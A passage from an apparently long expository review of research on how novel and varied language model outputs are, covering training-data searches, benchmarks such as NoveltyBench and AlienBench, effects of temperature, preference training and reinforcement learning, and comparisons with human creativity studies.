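The odds that a writer would call a phrase creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty. Writers did not call 91 percent of the phrases in the top quarter for novelty creative, but this is weaker evidence against the measure than it seems, because they called only 7 percent of all phrases creative. The measure also misses many creative phrases, about a quarter of which had below-average n-gram novelty.

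Rare phrases in the *New Yorker* passages fitted their context as well as common ones did. In OLMo-2's passages, however, the odds that a phrase fitted fell by almost 40 percent with each standard deviation increase in rarity. In the follow-up, GPT-5 described someone saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a very rare phrase that did not impress the writer who rated it. A language model may therefore score high on n-gram novelty partly because it has written something odd.

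### Familiar meaning in new words

Davydov and colleagues compared meanings instead of word sequences. They searched the complete pretraining corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, and tested the versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Given the first 1,000 tokens of a human document, SmolLM wrote continuations about as close to its corpus as the human ones were, and SmolLM2's were slightly closer. Without an opening, both stayed closer to their data. The researchers conclude that models reuse their data over much longer stretches than earlier studies had found. This is compatible with McCoy's results, because a paraphrased paragraph may share no long word sequence with its source.

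They then looked only at correct answers. These stayed close to the corpus on school mathematics problems, since there are few ways to state a correct solution, but were further from it on questions about common misconceptions. Across these tests and a rewriting task, the smaller SmolLM2 models generally produced more novel outputs than the larger ones. Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained on examples of instructions and good responses, produced more novel outputs than base models. Both effects were weaker or absent in the older SmolLM family.

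A weakness of the finding about instruction tuning is that the researchers searched only the pretraining corpus, so anything a model learned from its instruction data counts as new. When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned SmolLM2 apologized that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. This answer scored 0.52, where 1 is the level of human text and lower scores mean more novelty, but the researchers suggest that the model learned to answer this way from instruction tuning. Some of the apparent novelty may therefore reflect what the model learned from its instruction data.

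The comparison between model sizes has a different problem, which is that it mostly compares answers to different questions. The small base model in the SmolLM2 family solved 40 of the mathematics problems and the large one solved 394, so most of the large model's correct answers are to problems the small one did not solve.

Individual scores are also noisy. When asked about a car that has to cover 480 miles at 30 miles an hour, the base model and the tuned model gave the same calculation in nearly the same words, but one answer scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. Medians over hundreds of answers are more reliable. A person who judged 149 pairs of answers, without knowing which model wrote each, agreed with the scores on which answer was more novel 83 percent of the time. The tuned models also remained more novel than the base models when the researchers used a different set of human answers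 as the baseline.

Even if instruction tuning moves answers away from the pretraining corpus, post-training could still make models more conventional, because a model's answers can all be far from the corpus but similar to one another.

### Searching without the training data

Showing that a model copies takes much less information than showing that it doesn't. Ahmed and colleagues needed only the books to show copying, because no model produces hundreds of pages of an existing novel by accident. To show that an output is not a copy, a researcher has to search everything the model trained on, including post-training data.

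Nobody outside the companies that build the strongest models can compare those models' outputs with their training data. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2 because it had the largest training set they could get access to. Saakyan and colleagues could measure rarity properly for the two OLMo models but only imprecisely for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, whose training data are secret. Nasr and colleagues could not publish the images that Imagen had copied, because its training set was private. Complete searches are therefore limited to models with open training data, the largest of which in the studies above is OLMo-2, with 32 billion parameters. Such models are weaker than the leading ones and may differ from them in ways that affect novelty. Size did seem to affect novelty in SmolLM2, though it had no consistent effect in GPT-2.

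With full access to the training data, researchers could determine whether a model's words or pictures are copies, but not whether its ideas are new. A model can apply an old argument to an unfamiliar subject, producing text far from any passage in the corpus, or express a new argument entirely in ordinary phrases. Someone who knows the field has to read a proof to tell whether it contains a new idea. Whether the proof is correct is a separate question, which searching the training data can't answer either.

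## How varied a language model's answers are

A model may write nearly the same story for everyone who asks, even if a search of the training corpus shows that the story is not a copy. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Fiction contains many other ways to continue those words, so the model was using only a small part of the range in its training data.

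Researchers measure how varied a model's answers are by sending it the same prompt many times and counting the different answers. They don't need access to the training data, so they can also test commercial chatbots.

### Ten answers to one question

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?" They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 models. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names was a repeat. To compare the answers, they used a classifier trained on their judgements. It agreed with them on 71 or 79 percent of test pairs (the paper gives both figures), so small differences between models mean little.

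| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The usefulness score rates the quality of each answer, gives no credit for repeats and counts later answers less, since a user may stop before reaching them. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24. Small models gave more varied answers than large ones from the same family, but this did not always make them more useful. Llama 3.2 1B gave nearly seven different answers and still scored below the largest model in its family, because many of its answers were poor.

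When asked for the best car, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in a paper by Zhang, Diddee and colleagues. Eight of the researchers named eight different cars, but they point out that each person would probably give the same answer every time. Repetition is therefore a fault only if a model should answer like a group of people rather than a single adviser. That standard seems right for riddles, but it is less clear that it applies to car recommendations.

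### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another model may not give a user much more varied ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

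It is hard to tell how much repetition a similarity of 0.8 represents. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent were above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61 percent of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same format.

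The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Answers from 25 models formed two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2 percent compared time to a river and 3.3 percent to weaving. Of 750 answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5 percent compared it to a river. One metaphor therefore dominates even more than the two clusters suggest. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. The team also tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

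### Whether the newest models are more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the everyday requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a standard creativity test, which asks for original uses of everyday objects. They sorted the models into nine successive periods and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models within each period. On the object test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times, varying which model represented each company, and the trend was downward every time.

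By this measure, the newest models are more alike than their predecessors, clearly on the object test and slightly on ordinary requests. Part of the change could be in style, because Patel and colleagues compared each list of uses as a single text. Lists with a similar layout could therefore score as more alike even if their ideas were no more similar than before.

They also took only one answer per prompt from each model, so their results do not show whether individual models repeat themselves more than before. Other evidence suggests that better models' answers are no more varied, and possibly less. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, grouped sampled answers by meaning and found that variety stayed flat or fell as Llama and Vicuna models became larger or newer. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do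 Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, found that models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, correlated negatively with their variety on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* (−0.59) and with their scores on NoveltyBench (−0.32).

Schapiro and colleagues also found that a model can do well on a creativity test and still repeat itself from one attempt to the next. In the test, the model lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but 39 of its 40 lists included "quasar".

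### Temperature

The simplest cause of repetition is a setting called temperature. Before drawing each token, a program can raise every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities in Jurafsky and Martin's example change from 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 to 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. With another common setting, top-p, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches p and removes the rest. If p is 0.9, this would remove the last of the original four.

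Zhang, Diddee and colleagues note that most companies' default settings use a lower temperature or a cut-off of this kind. The researchers instead sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The leading models still gave only two or three different answers, so their probabilities must already have been concentrated on a few answers.

### Preference training

In preference training, people rate or compare answers, and the model learns to produce answers that would get high ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that this narrows the range because people prefer text that feels familiar. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The researchers therefore write the reward as

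reward = true quality + α × log p_base(answer),

and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Training usually also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. The distribution that best balances the reward against the penalty is

p_trained(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model produces them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6. Raising each probability to the sixth power and rescaling gives about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. A mild preference for typical text has raised the first joke's probability from 0.5 to about 0.95. The effect is the same as that of a very low temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and the user can't switch it off.

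The size of the effect is less clear. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models after each stage of training, as one minus the poems' average similarity. Variety was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after training on example answers, and 10.8 percent after preference training. The larger drop came before preference training, so a bias in the ratings can't explain it. Some of that drop may be harmless, because base models often fail to follow a request and their failures count as variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on examples can increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the data.

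### Learning one token at a time

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on the next token is a poor way to teach the kind of planning needed to invent certain riddles. One example is "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever invents such a riddle has to think of the last word first, then find two unrelated things, here shoes and spies, that lead to it.

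One test of this idea uses artificial families. Each training example names two siblings and then their parent, and the model has to produce new examples of the same form. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But during training the model already has both siblings when it predicts the parent, so it can learn to look up the parent they share. It then doesn't learn to choose the parent first, and has to learn which siblings belong together pair by pair. With five parents who each have 100 children, there are 500 links between parent and child but about 50,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

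The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Training a model with 2 billion parameters to predict several tokens at once raised its score nearly fivefold on some tasks. Models trained to predict only the next token failed mostly by copying their training data. Both kinds of model still generated one token at a time when tested, so the difference came from training. The researchers' argument is therefore much narrower than Cropley's, which would apply to any model that generates one token at a time.

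These are small artificial tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. When they trained larger models to summarize news articles, predicting several tokens at once made the summaries only slightly more varied. They did not test models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such models might be able to choose the punchline before starting the riddle.

### A model without memory

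In *Novelty Nets*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives a more general reason for repetition. Whether a sample is new depends on what came before it, so a picture is new only the first time a model generates it. A model that doesn't change and has no record of its earlier outputs can't take them into account. No training method can guarantee that such a model will keep producing new things across separate requests, so something has to change between them.

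The argument is sound, but a lack of memory only makes repeats possible. A fair 20-sided die has no memory either, and ten rolls give about eight different numbers on average. A model with a million equally probable stories would almost never repeat one in ten attempts. Repeats are common because the model puts most of the probability on a few stories.

Gwern proposes adding a small network that memorizes everything a service has generated and steers each new output away from it. A simpler form of memory is to keep earlier answers in the conversation and ask for a different one. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues did this, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave answers about as varied as those of eight people. Instructing the models to give unique answers without showing them the earlier ones made little difference. But this memory covers only one conversation, so the model can still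 give the next user the same list.

### What widens the range, and what it costs

Apart from raising the temperature, which eventually produces gibberish, a user can ask for several answers at once. In the method that gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name, the prompt asks for five answers along with the probability of each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that this raised the variety of creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. They also had people rate how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

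| Task | One answer per request | Five answers per request | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement in jokes came from asking for five, while for stories the probabilities mattered more. Both methods somewhat lowered quality, as judged by another language model. The drop was smaller for larger models, and their quality could improve if they also reasoned step by step before answering.

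The probabilities may matter less for factual questions. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities when asked to list them all, but 77.6 percent with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*.

Some prompts change the wording of the answers more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models that they were poets known for startling imagery, and one measure of the spread of the models' metaphors more than tripled. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and that increase could easily be chance. The researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were any good.

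Putting a random string before the answer can also make a model's answers more varied. Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string in front of every training example. The trained model then produced varied outputs when given new strings, even when it always chose the most probable token. The researchers do not fully understand why. *String Seed of Thought* needs no special training. It prompts the model to write a random string and work out its answer from that string. Sakana AI, which developed the method, reports that it beat other approaches on NoveltyBench.

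Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers in the preference data, or that reward novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Whether rewards for correct answers teach anything new

In mathematics and programming, software can check answers automatically. Developers have a model attempt each problem many times, then train it to make the successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

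The usual way to tell is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. These are the averages over the two problems:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
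|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained on mathematics using such rewards. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models found. The researchers conclude that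 this training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and reduces the number of problems it can solve.

With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning. On a much harder competition, this was true of five of the six problems they could judge clearly. They also tested programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

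*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if it follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. This order could plausibly help because a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, and gets 16 attempts in training, will almost never receive a reward to learn from. If practice on easier problems first raises its success rate to 1 percent, it has a 15 percent chance of a reward in 16 attempts. The model could then learn from more problems as training continues.

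The dispute also depends on what counts as an existing ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024. This is a good reply for the problems they tested, but not for a problem that a base model would solve once in a billion attempts. If training raised that rate to half of all attempts, the model would have gained a new ability for every practical purpose. For the same reason, the proofs of open problems that current models have found don't show whether training created the ability to find them.

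Yue and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to the methods of the time. They suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. They found that a model can already gain new ways of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's solutions, although this requires having a stronger model.

### Combination and exploration in computer code

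*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Boden's kinds of creativity, combination and exploration, with 1,859 programming problems. For combination, a language model merged working programs from different fields, such as data processing and graph algorithms, and wrote a problem that the merged program would solve. For exploration, the model solved an ordinary problem, banned the technique it had used, and tried again, adding bans until it could no longer find a solution. The models being tested then had to solve these problems.

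The score multiplies quality by novelty. Quality is whether the program passes its tests, so a novel program that fails them scores zero. Novelty is the program's distance from earlier solutions, measured with both an embedding and short sequences of characters. For exploration, the earlier solution is one written before the bans, and for combination, the earlier solutions are the programs that were combined. Three experts found 89.1 percent of a sample of problems valid, and expert rankings of creativity agreed fairly well with the automatic rankings (correlation 0.78).

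Larger models did substantially better at combination, but improved much less at exploration. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model overall, was better than others at combination but slightly worse at exploration, and it solved fewer than 60 percent of the problems of either kind on the first attempt. Among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, creativity scores rose with size mainly because more of the programs worked, while novelty levelled off or fell. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models have more techniques to combine but are also more likely to produce the usual solution. This fits the results on NoveltyBench, although CreativeBench compares each program with a reference solution rather than with the model's other attempts.

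The scores for combination and exploration are not directly comparable. A program that merges two others will differ from each of them almost automatically, and the typical novelty score was more than twice as high for combination as for exploration. A low exploration score may also mean only that the bans made the problem too hard. Letting models reason at length before answering clearly helped with exploration, where a model has to find another approach once the obvious one is banned, but made almost no difference to combination.

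## Comparing models with people

People also stay close to familiar examples when they try to invent something new, and psychologists were measuring this decades before chatbots existed. Their experiments matter here because relying on known examples is a particular weakness of models only if people do it less.

### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine an animal that lived on a distant planet. Most of their animals had eyes, legs, and matching left and right sides. Asking people to use their wildest imagination made little difference. Professional science-fiction writers mostly kept these features too, as Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) note in *AlienBench*, a benchmark that gives the same task to language models.

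Ward called his explanation the path of least resistance. It takes less effort to think of a particular animal and change it than to start from an abstract question, such as how an animal might find food in the dark. People tend to use the first animal that comes to mind.

In 2002 Ward and four colleagues tested this explanation. Thirty students listed the first 20 animals they could think of. The researchers scored each animal by dividing the number of students who listed it by its average position on their lists, so an animal on 20 lists, in fifth place on average, would score 4. Another 71 students drew an animal from a planet very different from Earth and then wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five of them named specific Earth animals, and they tended to name those with high scores (a correlation of 0.53).

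Humans were the main exception. Only one of the 30 students had listed humans as animals, but 12 of the 71 based their alien on humans, more than on any other species. Without humans, the correlation rises to 0.72. Students who named an Earth animal also drew creatures that were rated less original, averaging 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the rest.

Students often relied on familiar examples even when the task or instructions discouraged it. When the researchers asked for tools that a species without arms or legs could use, 72 percent of students still started from familiar tools, and many just added a mouthpiece. With imaginary fruit, the share who relied on real fruit fell only from 66 to 62 percent when students were told to be as creative as possible, but it fell to 48 percent when they were told not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth.

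*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises the objection that a word like "animal" invites people to think of animals they know, and describes an experiment that used abstract shapes instead. People looked at a group of shapes and added another. Their additions were more imaginative when they had to explain their thinking, but not when the group included an odd shape. How closely people stick to known examples therefore depends partly on how they approach the task.

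### Flu viruses and crystals

Most of Ward's students seem to have copied a remembered example and tweaked it. Jern and Kemp found that people can also build new examples from parts. They gave 30 students eight cards, each with four letters arranged in a circle, and told them that each card showed the genome of a flu virus from that year. The four letters formed two pairs, and each pair had its own four possible versions. This allowed 16 viruses, and the cards showed half of them. Each student then guessed three more viruses that were likely to appear.

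There are about 65,000 ways to fill four positions from 16 letters, and only eight complete the set. Fifty-seven percent of the students' guesses were among those eight, and no other guess came up more than twice. Copying a card and changing one letter would have broken up a pair. Students who wrote on a tablet usually finished one pair before starting the other, and typically paused in between. In a second experiment, some pairs appeared on more cards than others, and the most common guess joined the two most frequent pairs.

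This is much like drawing a withheld combination of shape and colour. The students needed only eight cards, while the diffusion models that Sethi and colleagues trained needed thousands of pictures. But the students had years of practice with letters and patterns before they saw the first card.

Jern and Kemp then studied how people generate new categories. They told 22 students that a space probe had collected two types of crystal from a planet, and showed them four crystals of each type. Crystals of the same type had the same hue, and in one condition the longer crystals had stronger colours. The students then designed six crystals of a third type. In their new categories, length and strength of colour again rose together, with an average correlation of 0.70. When longer crystals had weaker colours in the examples, the average was −0.71. In a further experiment, students could only make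 crystals of lengths that none of the examples had, which ruled out copying. Most still kept the pattern, though less consistently.

People can create a new category after seeing two others, but the new categories closely resembled the old ones, usually with a different hue and the same rule. The task encouraged this, because students were guessing what a real crystal would look like and had no reason to be original.

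In the second flu experiment, the students also guessed the virus with the two rarest pairs more often than independent sampling would predict. Several explained that they were trying to balance the frequencies, which repeated sampling from a model does not do. The students could do this because they remembered their earlier guesses.

### Ward's task for language models

AlienBench scores descriptions of alien creatures on ten features: symmetry, sense organs, locomotion, body plan, covering, reproduction, metabolism, communication, habitat and cognition. Each feature gets a 1 if it differs in kind from that of a typical Earth animal and a 0 otherwise. A creature with six legs gets a 0 for locomotion because it still walks, and one that rolls gets a 1. A feature the description leaves out also gets a 0. The total, from 0 to 10, is the Ward Departure Score, which Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen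 use to measure structural novelty.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Ministral 3, an open model with only 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 descriptions for each of six prompts (1,800 in all). Three other models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored every description, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The total scores agreed closely across the three models (0.913, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the scores for sense organs agreed only moderately.

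| Prompt | Lowest model | Average of ten models | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A creature on an alien planet | 2.16 (GPT-6 Luna) | 4.1 | 6.88 (Ministral 3) |
| As different from Earth creatures as possible | 8.68 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 9.3 | 9.87 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| A planet with no light | 2.37 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 4.0 | 7.11 (Ministral 3) |
| Ten times Earth's gravity | 0.34 (GPT-6 Luna) | 2.2 | 4.18 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
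| Oceans of liquid ammonia | 3.67 (GPT-6 Luna) | 5.2 | 5.94 (Grok 4.7) |
| Full detail about its biology | 2.16 (GPT-6 Luna) | 5.1 | 7.27 (Ministral 3) |

The researchers also gave the first prompt to 100 people, who averaged 1.93. Every model had a higher average, but GPT-6 Luna's lead was small enough that it could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for people runs from 1.57 to 2.31.

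The second row shows that the models could depart further from Earth animals than they did on the basic prompt. When told to make the creature as different as possible, every model departed from Earth animals on nearly every feature. Ministral 3, the highest scorer on the basic prompt, came second from last on this one. The basic prompt therefore mostly measures what a model does by default. AlienBench did not give people the second prompt, so it can't show whether they would have improved as much. In Ward's earlier work, people told to make their creatures wildly different still gave them many features of Earth animals.

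Small changes in wording also had large effects. One alternative prompt used "organism" and "a planet other than Earth" instead of "creature" and "an alien planet". Every model's score rose, and the average went from 4.1 to about 6.5, an increase larger than the gap between people and the average model. "Organism" may suggest microbes and plants, while "creature" suggests animals. If so, the models were following something like Ward's path of least resistance.

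### Why people scored so low

Part of the gap comes from the length of the descriptions. People had to write at least 100 words, while Grok 4.7's descriptions averaged 968 tokens and Ministral 3's averaged 1,916. A missing feature counts as Earth-like, so a short description is likely to score low. Only 5 to 7 percent of people's descriptions departed from Earth animals in reproduction, communication or cognition, which a short description could easily leave out.

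Among the models, Grok 4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick had the most departures for their length, at 0.60 per 100 tokens. If people wrote 150 words on average, or about 200 tokens, their rate would be nearly 1 per 100 tokens. This comparison is biased against the models, because a long description soon has few features left on which it could depart. But it shows that either people or models could score higher, depending on how one adjusts for length.

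The people were also paid participants recruited through a website. The advertisement offered £0.75 for a task of about five minutes, but half of them took more than 11 minutes. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen point out that such participants have a reason to finish quickly, and don't regard the result as a final human baseline. The instructions also barred people, but not the models, from describing a creature from a book, film or game. The models had probably trained on decades of science fiction, and perhaps on Ward's own work, and the score doesn't show whether they invented an alien or remembered one.

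Another weakness of the scoring is that it measures distance from a typical Earth animal rather than from all life on Earth. A jellyfish is radially symmetrical, moves by jet propulsion, and has no head or central brain. Under the benchmark's rules, an accurate description of one could score about five, more than most of the models scored on the basic prompt. Ministral 3 compared one of its creatures to a jellyfish, a winged serpent and a circuit board, and the judges gave the creature a 6. Combining familiar things like this can be creative, but it falls short of imagining an unfamiliar form of life.

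For these reasons, AlienBench is weak evidence that models are more imaginative than people, but much better evidence that people also fall back on what they know. Ward's students and most of the science-fiction writers invented aliens that resemble known animals, so anyone who dismisses a model for doing this would have to dismiss them too.

### Drawing a symbol after seeing it once

The amount of prior exposure is easier to control in one-shot drawing, where a model sees a single example of a symbol and produces variations of it. Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten symbols from 50 alphabets with 20 drawings of each. They trained several image models on most of the symbols, gave them one drawing of each of the remaining 150, and compared the results with people's drawings on two measures:

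- Diversity is the standard deviation of a symbol's drawings, after a trained network has turned each drawing into a list of features.
- Recognizability is how often a classifier that has seen one example each of 20 symbols identifies the drawing correctly.

As with novelty and fidelity, a model needs to do well on both.

The generative adversarial networks produced recognizable drawings that were too much alike. The variational autoencoders generally produced more varied drawings that were harder to recognize. The balance between diversity and recognizability depended heavily on training. One kind of autoencoder learned from several drawings of the same symbol at a time. Increasing the number of drawings from 2 to 20 cut its diversity from 2.4 to 1.2 and raised its recognizability from 53 to 96 percent. The best version of this model came close to people on both measures.

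These models are several years old, and the result is weak evidence about current image generators. The human drawings are also a modest standard, since people were trying to copy a symbol, not vary it. But 20 different people drew each symbol, so the diversity of their drawings includes differences in handwriting. The best model matched the variety of a group, which is probably more than one person would produce by copying the same letter 20 times.

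### Ten unrelated words

The difference between one person and a group matters even more in tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. One such test is the Divergent Association Task, in which GPT-5.4 kept listing "quasar" among its ten unrelated nouns. A program measures how far apart the words are in meaning, and the score is the average distance multiplied by 100.

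Shen and Uzzi (2026), working with Dawei Wang and others, gave this test to people and language models in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Patel and colleagues report a sample of 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses. *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in *HKU Bulletin*, a magazine from Wang and Shen's university, reports that people and models both averaged about 79, but that people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 while the models' ranged only from 70 to 85. Sample size can't explain the models' narrower range, because they gave more than 20 times as many answers, which would normally widen it.

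Shen argues that language models should match people's average score because they learn from human data. This explanation seems incomplete, because a model that faithfully imitated thousands of people would also reproduce the spread of their scores, including an occasional 35 or 95. The models' scores span a narrower range, and post-training is one plausible cause. Losing the high scores matters more than losing the low ones, some of which probably came from people who weren't trying. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, an earlier version of the study, also found people ahead at the top of the range.

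*Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 100,000 people on the same task. Models such as GPT-4 scored higher than the average person but well below highly creative people, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. The result for highly creative people is similar to the previous study's, but the result for the average person is different. The two studies used different people and models, which could easily reverse a small difference between averages. Both mostly tested older models.

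A high score is limited evidence of novelty. The test compares the ten words only with one another, so a memorized list could get a top score. The words also don't have to serve any purpose. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) used a version of the test that also takes appropriateness into account. Smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers.

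People and models differ most clearly when researchers pool many lists. Shen, Wang and their colleagues drew 1,000 words at random from the human lists and 1,000 from the models' lists. On average, the human sample contained 577 different words and the models' sample 181. Patel and colleagues mention another comparison in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90 percent of the models' lists. The same kind of repetition appears when different models answer ordinary requests.

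Some comparisons favour people less strongly. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* describes a 2024 study with problem-solving and writing tasks, in which ten answers from one model were together as creative as the answers of 8 to 10 people. After that, it took two more answers to match each extra person. If that rate held, 100 answers would match about 54 people. A model can therefore replace a small brainstorming group more easily than a large one.

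A single person would probably repeat words too, but a population is the right comparison for judging what happens when thousands of people ask the same chatbot instead of writing their own lists. Patel and colleagues cite an experiment in which writers who received ideas from a language model produced better and more creative stories than writers who worked alone, but the stories were also more alike. An editor choosing among a few hundred such stories would have less variety to choose from, even though each writer benefited.

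## Discoveries that can be checked

When a model solves a famous open problem, researchers can be nearly certain that the solution was not in its training data, because mathematicians would have noticed if someone had published one. In 2026 AI systems solved several such problems, and a computer can check many of the solutions without access to the training data. The parts of a solution may still be old, so mathematicians' assessments of the ideas also matter.

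### How checking finds rare outputs

A verifier is a procedure, such as a proof checker or a laboratory test, that decides whether an output is correct. With a verifier, a model can find answers that it would almost never give in a single attempt. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the pass@k formula gives:

| Attempts | Chance of finding the answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
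| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

Someone who sampled this model a few hundred times would probably conclude that it could not produce the answer at all.

The verifier has to be extremely reliable when good answers are rare. If one attempt in a million is right and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a million attempts will produce about 100 accepted bad answers and, on average, one good one. An accepted answer then has only about a 1 percent chance of being right. Proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, almost never make this kind of mistake, but there is no comparable test for whether a novel is good.

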